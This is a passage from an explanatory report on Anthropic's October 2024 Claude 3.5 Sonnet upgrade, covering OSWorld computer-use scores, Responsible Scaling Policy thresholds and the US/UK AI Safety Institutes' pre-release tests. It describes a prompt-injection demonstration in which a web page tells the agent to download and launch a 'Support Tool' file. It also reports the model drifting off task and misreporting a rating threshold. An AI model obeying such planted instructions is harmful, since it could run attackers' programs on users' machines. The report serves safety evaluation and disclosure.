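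The impossible tasks complicate the comparison with other systems, because an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, slightly more than the next-best system. Anthropic did not report how many of the October model's 55 successes were on impossible tasks, so the model may have carried out well under 55 tasks.

### The missing score for the June model

Anthropic published no OSWorld score for the June model, so there is no before-and-after figure for computer use, the most novel part of the upgrade. The closest substitute is the 2.42% that Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model until June, scored from screenshots alone in Xie and colleagues' experiments. *Agent S* (2024) describes tests of an earlier Claude Sonnet on the same tasks, but that agent received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots and had the help of extra software.

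The June model probably scored below 8%. If it had scored higher, Anthropic would presumably have mentioned it as the next-best system, though the company may never have run the test on it. The June model's difficulty with coordinates also suggests a low score. The upgrade therefore probably at least doubled the success rate, but the rate started very low, and the October model still failed most of the tasks.

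### Early tests and known weaknesses

On the day of release, Willison asked the model to open his website and search it for pelicans, and it succeeded the first time. It also compiled and ran two small programs, installed a video tool, and used a web page to count entries in his blog's database. It failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle, filling several squares with numbers that broke the rules. Willison blamed this on Claude's poor Sudoku skills.

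Anthropic said the model had difficulty with some actions that people find effortless, including scrolling, dragging and zooming. In its post on the research, it said the model could not yet attempt dragging or zooming at all. The model also saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them.

The model also made mistakes unrelated to aiming the mouse. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. In an example in the model card, the user asks for a coffee shop in Buenos Aires rated at least 4.5, but according to the caption, the model saved cafes rated above 4.3, "as instructed". The discrepancy is unexplained, but either the model got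 the threshold wrong or Anthropic misprinted one of the numbers.

Several companies were already trying computer use when Anthropic announced it, some on tasks that took hundreds of steps. Replit, which makes programming tools, was using it to check apps while its own agent built them. Anthropic did not report how often these trials succeeded.

### Misuse and hidden instructions

Anthropic's safety testers identified four ways people might abuse computer use: opening accounts in bulk, spreading content in bulk, getting past age checks, and filling in forms abusively. They considered none an imminent risk. The company's announcement also mentioned spam, misinformation and fraud. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort activity into types, to detect when computer use was happening and whether it was causing harm.

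The release came two weeks before the November 2024 US elections. Anthropic monitored requests related to the elections and steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. Anthropic thought computer use was too limited to add much to the risks that existing tools posed.

Users with honest intentions could also run into trouble through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Instructions planted on a web page, for example, reach the model in a screenshot along with the rest of the page. Anthropic warned that the model would sometimes follow such instructions even when they conflicted with the user's.

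Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, soon showed how easy this was. According to Willison, Rehberger made a web page with text asking the computer to download a file called "Support Tool" and launch it. A successful injection in an ordinary chat may produce a bad answer, but with computer use it could make the model run an attacker's program.

Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompt injection, but its model card has no figures on how often attacks still worked. It advised developers to take four precautions:

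- run the model in a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one;
- limit its access to sensitive data;
- restrict its internet access to the sites that the task requires;
- have a person oversee sensitive tasks.

The first two limit the damage from a successful attack, and the third reduces the number of pages that could carry one. All four also make computer use less useful. The vendor task requires company data and several websites, and it saves less time if an employee has to approve every form.

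Anthropic concluded that computer use did not change its assessment of catastrophic risk. It argued for introducing the ability then and starting to deal with the safety problems before more dangerous models had it too.

### OSWorld scores since 2024

Scores on OSWorld rose quickly over the next two years, but the test also changed. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it, released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixes to about 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, some instructions had several reasonable meanings, and some scripts rejected correct answers. The lab also began running other developers' agents itself before listing their scores as verified.

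Some faults in the original test had made tasks impossible to pass, so part of the rise in scores since October 2024 comes from repairs to the test. The lab's verified results, copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), do not include the October model. The table therefore shows that model's score on the original test, followed by the verified scores of later Claude models.

| Model | Date of result | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
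|---|---|---|---|---|
| October model (original test) | October 2024 | 14.9% | 22.0% | not reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | not reported | not reported | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | not reported | not reported | 86.0% |

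Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly matched the students' 72.36% less than a year and a half after the October release, and Claude Fable 5 clearly beat it. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's own score for Fable 5 as 85.0%, close to the lab's figure. The highest verified score, 90.2%, came from an agent by the company Intelligence Indeed that could write code as well as use the mouse. The students were new to the programs, though, so experienced office workers might have done better.

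Epoch AI examined all the tasks in a later version of OSWorld and found that about 10% had serious errors, so the best agents may have little room left to improve. It also found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. A higher score may therefore reflect better programming more than better use of the screen. Epoch AI still thought much of the progress was real.

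In June 2026, the OSWorld team released a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which replaces the short tasks with 108 complete pieces of professional work that involve several programs. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the median time for a person is about 1.6 hours, some 50 times as long as in the original test. Agents get a partial score for the parts they complete and a strict score for finishing the whole job.

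On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%, both with a limit of 150 steps. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it allowed the model 500 steps and changed some of the tasks and the grading. Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores, warns against comparing this result directly with those from the official set-up. Fable 5.1's strict score was 41.7%, so it left more than half of the jobs unfinished.

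## What Anthropic's safety policy required and what the company decided

Anthropic was applying its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) when it concluded that computer use did not change its assessment of catastrophic risk. Under this voluntary policy, the company tests its models for catastrophic risks and matches its safeguards to what it finds. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. A rewritten version took effect on 15 October 2024, one week before the October model's release.

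### Safeguards and thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), these are based on biosafety levels, the grades of protection for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Each level has a deployment standard, which limits misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, which protects the weights from theft. In October 2024, Anthropic kept all its models under ASL-2. At that level, the company trains models to refuse harmful requests, scans for misuse automatically, and maintains enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, as well as attempts by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies to steal its weights.

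Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to move from ASL-2 to stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. The October 2024 version had two thresholds, an early checkpoint, and one area in which the company had not yet set a threshold.

| Area | Ability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security |
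| AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-3 security |
| Autonomy checkpoint | Completes a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | More testing, with ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready |
| Cyber operations | No threshold yet | Continuing assessment |

If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it has to act as though the model has crossed it.

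### "Notably more capable"

Anthropic does not have to make that case in full for every model. It begins with a preliminary assessment, which asks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions is enough:

- the model does notably better on automated tests in risky subjects, which the policy defines as an increase of at least 4x in effective compute;
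- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation have accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Anthropic announced on 15 October that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over this role. If neither condition holds and the officer doesn't order an assessment, the company need not test the model further.

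Under the policy, Anthropic compares a model with the last one assessed, regardless of name, so the same rules would have applied to the October model if it had been called Claude 4. Preliminary assessments cover existing models as well as new ones. A model that Anthropic has not changed can still become due for a comprehensive assessment, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

### Effective compute

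Effective compute measures the scale of training by its results, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more arithmetic. Suppose developers train a baseline model with compute *C*, and know from other models how performance rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They then train a new model and measure its performance. If the old methods would have needed compute *C′* to match it, effective compute has increased by a factor of *K* = *C′*/*C*. A new model trained with twice the arithmetic, and with algorithms that get twice as much out of each operation, has a *K* of 4 and meets the condition.

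Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted mix of data from subjects such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to a similar measure.

The measure applies to pretrained models, so it does not include gains from post-training. The six-month condition is meant to cover those gains, and Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate them.

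Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that between 2018 and 2024, training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x a year, while better algorithms contributed a further 2.8x a year and post-training another 3x. The first two figures multiply to about 11.8x a year, and at that pace a developer reaches 4x in a little under seven months. A typical developer would therefore meet the two conditions at about the same time.

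At 3x a year, post-training alone gives about 1.4x in four months and takes 15 months to reach 4x. Even if the measure counted post-training, an upgrade that relied on it entirely would probably not reach 4x in four months, although a single upgrade can exceed the average rate.

### Whether the October model reached 4x

Anthropic stated in June that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though better than Claude 3 Opus, did not reach the 4x threshold for effective compute. It published no equivalent statement for the October model.

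It seems more likely that the two Sonnets share a pretrained base. If they do, pretraining added nothing between June and October, and the October model was below the 4x threshold whether Anthropic compared it with the June model or with Opus.

If Anthropic pretrained again, the choice of baseline matters. Suppose effective compute rose 2.5x from Opus to the June model and 2x from there to the October model. Neither step reaches 4x, but together they make 5x. Anthropic can catch a series of small steps like this by comparing each model with the last one it assessed rather than the last one it released.

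Anthropic's safety policy defines "notably more performant" as a 4x increase in effective compute. The October model did better than its predecessor in every risky subject that Anthropic tested, which might make it "notably more performant" in ordinary English, but higher test scores do not meet the policy's condition by themselves.

### Whether six months had passed

The second condition depends on when Anthropic had last carried out a comprehensive assessment, and its documents point to different answers.

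The June model card suggests that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the last model to undergo a full evaluation. Anthropic wrote there that it had run its full evaluation protocol on Opus and that the June model did not trigger the protocol. The company voluntarily tested the June model for the same kinds of risk. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 20 May, also describes the tests of Opus as the most recent set.

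Other evidence suggests a later date. On Anthropic's public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the entry for 15 October 2024 refers readers to overviews of past capability assessments for both Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same entry, the company admits that it finished its most recent evaluations three days late under its 2023 policy, which required it to re-test its most capable model every three months. The entry doesn't give the date of the late evaluations or the model tested, so they could have been the June tests or another round in about September.

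| Last comprehensive assessment | Time before 22 October 2024 | Six months passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, about March | More than seven months | Yes |
| June model, about June | About four months | No |
| Routine re-test, perhaps in September | About one month | No |

In the October model card, Anthropic wrote that the upgrade "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol". That statement is hard to reconcile with the policy if Anthropic was counting from Opus. The company presumably knew the dates, so it was probably counting from the June tests or a later round. But if it counted from June, it treated as comprehensive a set of tests that it had placed outside the full protocol at the time. Anthropic has not said publicly which assessment it used as the baseline.

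If it was the June one, the policy change made a difference, because four months is longer than the old three-month interval but shorter than the new six-month one. The October model would have been due for a full round of tests under the rules that applied until the week before its release.

### What Anthropic tested and found

A comprehensive assessment has four parts. Anthropic has to:

- map out the most likely ways that someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
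- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring those skills out, including with versions of the model that have had no training to refuse;
- forecast informally how much further training and elicitation could raise the results before the next round.

Staff then write a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model can stay under ASL-2. Before a release, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The company also promises to publish a summary.

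Anthropic tested the October model in three areas even though it considered the full protocol unnecessary. For CBRN weapons, it used automated tests of knowledge, measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks, and had people probe the model by hand. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. For autonomy, it set software engineering tasks, such as changing a project's code so that it passes a set of tests.

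The October model was stronger in all three areas. It did better on knowledge and practical skills related to CBRN weapons, solved more capture-the-flag challenges of certain types, and was better at software engineering. Anthropic nevertheless judged that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards in any area, and kept it under ASL-2.

The company published no scores to support this. The model card covers the risk tests in less than two pages and gives the direction of each change, but not its size or how close the model came to a threshold. If the danger level on some test were 75%, a rise from 20% to 30% would be reassuring but a rise from 60% to 70% would not, and the model card's wording fits either one.

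Anthropic explained its method somewhat more fully in June. It had set "thresholds of concern" in advance for each area. If the June model had exceeded one, a council made up of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of the testing teams and outside experts would have decided what to do. Anthropic also described its elicitation methods, which it used to estimate what the model could do without its training to refuse. The October card mentions neither the thresholds nor the council, and on elicitation it says only that the methods were stronger than before.

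The model card also calls the tests "comprehensive", although it states that the full protocol was not triggered. Anthropic may have done most of a comprehensive assessment. But it published no summary of a Capability Report for the October model, so outsiders cannot check the tests against the four requirements.

Later events support the decision to stay at ASL-2. Anthropic also kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model released in February 2025, under ASL-2. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model it placed under ASL-3 (Fortune, 2025). These later judgements are also Anthropic's own, but at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company published far more detail about its tests alongside the decision. The policy evaluations run from page 23 to page 41 of that model's system card.

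### The reasoning on computer use

Anthropic also considered whether the ability to operate a computer created a catastrophic risk that its existing tests would miss. It concluded that the tests were adequate for a model at this level and gave a preliminary reason for each area.

On CBRN weapons, Anthropic argued that computer use alone adds little extreme risk unless the model also does well on tests of knowledge and skills. This is convincing for a model that completed only 15% to 22% of the tasks in OSWorld, because someone trying to make a weapon can use a website without help and usually lacks expertise. But the argument makes the conclusion depend on the knowledge and skills tests, and Anthropic did not publish how much the October model had improved on them.

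On cybersecurity, Anthropic conceded that computer use might help novices by running attack programs for them through a graphical interface. It thought that people who needed this much help would also lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. But the same model could supply some of that knowledge, since it had also improved at capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic did not discuss the two abilities in combination. The policy also set no cyber threshold to compare them with, so the finding that the model did not need ASL-3 rested more on judgement here than in the other areas.

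Anthropic argued that its main concern about autonomy was a model's skill in software engineering, and that a model does not need to see a screen to write software. The coding results support this, since the October model made its largest published gain on SWE-bench Verified, where it worked without a mouse or screenshots.

### Software engineering and the 2–8 hour checkpoint

That gain was in the skill Anthropic used as its early indicator for autonomy. The company reasoned that a model unable to complete a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks could not replace a researcher or greatly speed up AI development. If a model stayed below this checkpoint, Anthropic did not have to test for the AI research threshold itself.

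Anthropic did not publish the results of its autonomy tests or say what score would have caused concern. The closest public figures come from its own coding test, which the company described in June as similar to the autonomy tests. The score on the coding test later rose from 64% to 78%.

The October model was probably still well short of the checkpoint. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer an hour at most, and the model failed about half of the benchmark's problems. It was therefore unlikely to complete a wide range of tasks that take most of a working day. But the benchmark contains very few tasks of that length, so its scores are only indirect evidence.

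Under the 2023 policy, a model that could do such tasks would have automatically needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new policy, in effect from 15 October 2024, it needed only further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the old threshold before it understood the threats well, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. There is no sign that Anthropic made the change with the October model in mind, but it relaxed the rule in the area where the upgraded model had improved most.

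### Criticism and replies

The rewritten policy drew criticism on the day it appeared. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, welcomed parts of it but objected to the looser schedule, the quality of the testing and the company's freedom to judge itself. Anthropic employees replied in the comments.

The complaint about the schedule was that the policy promised to test models "routinely" without setting an interval between preliminary assessments. In the post's example, Anthropic checks a model after 5.5 months, finds that six months have not yet passed, and does not check again until month 7.5. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team answered that the policy did commit the company to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The critic accepted that this was the intention, but wanted a sentence that outsiders could hold the company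 to. The uncertainty over the October model's baseline shows why such a sentence would be useful.

Anthropic defended the longer interval by saying that a three-month deadline had made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The critic thought six months was fine for the time being, but that as models came closer to being dangerous, developers should test the final version before release and not rely on results from months earlier. Anthropic tested the October model before releasing it, but said the policy did not require this.

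The complaint about testing began with Anthropic's own review of the policy's first year, in which the company reported that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the 2023 policy called for, a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company nevertheless considered the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" low.

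The critic did not believe this. The employee then clarified that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. The critic agreed with that conclusion. It is a reasonable defence of the earlier tests, but it depends on a wide margin, which narrows with each upgrade that makes a model stronger in every area. The missing scores for the October model are therefore more of a problem.

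The critic pointed out that the decision was at the discretion of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and asked for strong external audits. Another Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet carry out such an audit. A contributor from METR partly disagreed, writing that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity.

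Some critics also found the new policy vaguer than the old one, because it replaced preset tests with a general duty to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic said it made the change because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The LessWrong critic agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but noted that the 2023 version had not been very precise either.

### The trigger in later versions

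Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, took effect on 31 March 2025 and kept the "notably more capable" test word for word. It mainly added a second CBRN threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2, from May 2025, only narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to guard against.

Version 2.1 also dropped a promise from 2023 to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from May 2025, asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time, because it had a defined process for updates. That process requires board approval and a public record of the changes, but not the agreement of anyone outside the company.

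Anthropic rewrote the policy again in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Version 3.0 also adds a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

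Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026) relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It gives test results, describes the safeguards, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. The company can redact sensitive details but has to disclose that it has done so.

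Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The policy no longer includes the 4x figure or the six-month condition, and it gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

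In 2024, the trigger determined whether Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment. For a similar upgrade today, it would determine whether the company had to publish an analysis at the time of release or could wait for the next Risk Report, at most about six months later. There would be a good case for publishing immediately, since the October model beat its predecessor in every area of risk that Anthropic tested, but Anthropic would decide whether the gain was significant.

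The new wording largely removes the dispute over the baseline, because any public analysis of a model's risks counts, including one in a system card. The June model card would have qualified. The new wording also makes it easier for a series of small upgrades to avoid the trigger, if Anthropic publishes a short analysis of each model and compares the next model with it. The regular Risk Reports limit how long such a series could go without a fuller review.

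Anthropic still doesn't consider a model's name when it applies the policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for the policy's purposes compares it with the company's larger models and finds that it "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic also judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 against its most advanced models. In October 2024, Sonnet was the company's most capable model on most published tests, so the closest equivalent now would be an upgrade to one of those larger models.

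## What the US and UK institutes tested and found

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) tested the October model before its release and published scores, while Anthropic published none from its own risk tests. The institutes compared the model with the June model on tasks in cybersecurity, software, machine learning and general reasoning, and US AISI also published results in biology. The October model usually scored higher, but on most tests the lead could be due to chance. Its most consistent gains were on questions that an agent answers by searching for information and working with data.

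### The agreements that gave access

Both institutes depended on Anthropic's cooperation. On 29 August 2024, US AISI, part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after public release. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding.

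UK AISI had already tested the June model. Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version before the launch, and the institute shared its results with US AISI. MeriTalk reported that the two institutes had signed a partnership in April that allowed them to test models together. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, described Anthropic's sharing of the model as rare. At that time, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were thought to have given UK AISI any models.

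A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, criticised the June test because the British testers seemed to have had only the shallowest kind of access. It based this on Anthropic's model card, which described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal to the company. Testers with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users eventually find, because users have far more time and can draw on later techniques.

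The October model was the first Claude model Anthropic released after signing the August agreement, which is probably why it was the subject of the first joint test. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) confirms that the institutes had not previously shared results from parallel pre-release tests.

NIST's announcement does not define a "major new model". Anthropic gave the institutes early access to the October model for testing, even though the upgrade kept its old name and the company had concluded that it did not trigger the full testing protocol in Anthropic's own safety policy.

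### From first access to publication

US AISI and UK AISI described their procedure in a joint technical report. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The work had four steps:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read through the results, looking for faults that might have held the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the software environment to fix those faults.
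3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings.

Staff used the practice tasks to improve the agent without fitting it to the scored tasks. They still found some faults only after the full run. For example, UK AISI had to adjust a programming tool that kept timing out. In some cybersecurity tasks, its agent found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff counted those attempts as successes.

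The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October. They published the report on 19 November, four weeks after the release. They said their access period was limited but did not disclose its length.

The institutes also warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had set no pass mark and had measured abilities in only a few areas. Judging a risk also requires knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them compared with other tools, and what else stands in their way. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, calls the findings preliminary.

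### Four models side by side

The institutes treated the October model as a separate model and compared it with the June model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic had left OpenAI's o1 models out of its own comparisons because of the extra computation this reasoning takes.

GPT-4o and the June model had been public for months. If the October model was no more capable than they were, releasing it would add little to what people could already do, whether helpful or harmful. The comparison with the June model measured what the upgrade had added.

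For most tasks, the institutes ran the models as agents inside an isolated Linux system, with tools that included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor.

Staff tuned these agents mainly for the two Sonnets, to avoid underestimating the October model on tasks that could cause harm. This makes the October model's lead over OpenAI's models less trustworthy, since GPT-4o might have done better with an agent built for it. But the comparison between the two Sonnets is fairer than Anthropic's own on SWE-bench Verified, where the company optimised the scaffold for the October model alone.

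The institutes gave every model the same number of attempts and the same message limit, without adjusting for price. This matters less when comparing the two Sonnets, which cost the same per token.

### Pass@10

For tasks such as breaking into a system, the institutes used Pass@10, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of ten attempts. This suits such tasks because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, can try again if it has not, and may need to succeed only once. TAU-bench's pass^k is nearly the opposite, since it requires every attempt to succeed.

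If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. That chance is 65% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 97% for one that succeeds 30% of the time.

Pass@10 can therefore hide an improvement. If an upgrade raises a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 100%, its expected Pass@10 on that task barely changes. The average success rate in single attempts, called Pass@1, does show the gain. The institutes reported both measures for some tests.

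### October against June

The table gives the main scores for the two Sonnets. A task family is a group of similar tasks.

| Test | Size | Measure | June model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, easier tasks | 29 tasks | Pass@10 | 82% | 90% |
| UK cyber, harder tasks | 14 tasks | Pass@10 | 29% | 36% |
| Cybench (US) | 40 tasks | Single attempts | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Cybench (US) | 40 tasks | Pass@10 | 35% | 32.5% |
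| MLAgentBench (US) | 9 tasks | Average improvement | 46% | 57% |
| UK software engineering | 6 families | Single attempts | 64% | 66% |
| UK general reasoning | 6 families | Single attempts | 29% | 47% |

The scores for general reasoning rose most. In cybersecurity, where a jump would have worried the institutes more, the two models were close.

### Cybersecurity tasks

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Its own staff and outside experts wrote 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The easier tasks in the table need the skill of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security. The harder ones need the skill of an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. All the models failed the three tasks rated above apprentice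 level.

The October model solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%) and the June model solved four (29%), so the seven-point gain is one task. Each score has a standard error of about 12 or 13 points, so the result can't show whether the upgrade made the model better at this level. On the 29 easier tasks, the eight-point gain is about two tasks.

Results also varied by skill. The October model did best at exploiting known kinds of weakness at the easier level, where it solved 14 of 17 tasks and the June model solved 10. The two were about equal at discovering weaknesses and at working with operating systems. The four-task lead is modest evidence of a real difference. If the models were equally good and their results differed on exactly four tasks, all four would favour the October model one time in 16. The largest of several comparisons is also likely to show some gap like this by chance.

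UK AISI gave the October model human help with three tasks it had failed alone, to check whether poor elicitation explained the failures. A tester could add hints to the prompt or stop the agent mid-run and correct it. On the hardest task, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but made no progress with the last one, even with further hints. On another, it failed to produce working code even after a tester had supplied the right strategy and an outline of the program. On the third task, it formed a correct plan but could not carry it out. At least on these tasks, the model lacked the skill, and a better prompt alone would probably not have been enough.

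The October model did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones. Solutions to the public challenges might have been in its training data, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether that explained the gap because the two groups were too small and also differed in content.

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each agent had ten attempts at every challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. In single attempts, the October model succeeded 26.5% of the time and the June model 25.3%, with standard errors of more than six percentage points.

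The October model did slightly worse on Pass@10, solving 13 of the 40 challenges at least once. The averages for each model imply that the June model solved 14, two of them in only one of ten attempts. The difference is too small to tell which model was better, but it shows how much a Pass@10 score can depend on one or two lucky runs.

Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition, from two minutes to about 25 hours. Both Sonnets did well on the quick ones, but neither they nor the two OpenAI models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes. Allowing more messages would probably not have changed this for the October model, since its success rate fell by less than one percentage point when US AISI recalculated it with a limit of 50 messages instead of 100.

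### Machine learning and software

US AISI tested the model's ability to do AI development with MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program. In one task, the agent trains a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. US AISI used nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks and scored each from 0% to 100%, where 0% was the result of the starting program or a simple baseline and 100% was usually the best human result on a public leaderboard.

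Over five attempts at each task, the October model averaged 57% and the June model 46%. (The institutes' summary gives 48% for the best reference model, but their detailed results give 46%.) US AISI found no statistically significant improvement, because there were only nine tasks and the results varied greatly between them. The October model did better on six tasks, but it scored 10% against the June model's 47% on a task where the agent had to make a language model run faster. Task by task, the average gain was 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about eight.

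UK AISI used its own collection of task families, more than half of them adapted from METR's. The tasks take people between five minutes and 20 hours. The headline scores weight every family equally regardless of size, so a family with few tasks can change the scores a great deal.

The software engineering score rose from 64% for the June model to 66% for the October model, an increase held down by one of the six task families. That family consists of a single task, in which the agent has to build a fake copy of Anthropic's API that collects users' passwords for the real one. The June model succeeded in 50% of its attempts and the October model in 20%. On the other five families, the June model averaged 66% and the October model 75%.

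The weighting favoured the October model in general reasoning, where it scored 47% against the June model's 29%, the largest gain in the joint test. About half of the 18-point gain came from one family of only four tasks, in which the agent works out whether various activities make a profit. The October model succeeded on these tasks 87% of the time and the June model 30%. Without that family, the averages would be 39% for the October model and 29% for the June model.

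Still, the October model did better in all six reasoning families. The largest set of questions came from GAIA, a public benchmark of requests to an AI assistant, many of which require searching the web. The October model correctly answered 38% of the easiest GAIA questions, 24% of the middle level and 9% of the hardest, compared with 27%, 15% and 6% for the June model. These gains are smaller than the headline figure but are based on more questions.

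Both models failed almost completely on the longest tasks. Neither succeeded, for example, in writing a fast program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, which takes an expert about six hours. UK AISI's staff read the October model's attempts and found that it tried more varied solutions than the other models, which fits Anthropic's observation that it got stuck less often. But it did not try its program on a small sample first or measure which parts were slow, and it tended to go straight to a plausible solution without experimenting.

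### Biology and safeguards

US AISI tested the models' biology skills with five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that covers practical laboratory tasks such as reading a figure or finding the mistake in a procedure. Many other biology benchmarks test textbook facts, on which models already matched experts. Researchers with PhD-level expertise had also answered the LAB-Bench questions, so US AISI could compare the models with them.

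| Question set | Questions | October model compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with tools | 600 | Slightly better |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | About the same |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly worse |
| Laboratory procedures | 108 | Significantly worse |
| Multi-step cloning problems, with tools | 33 | Significantly worse |

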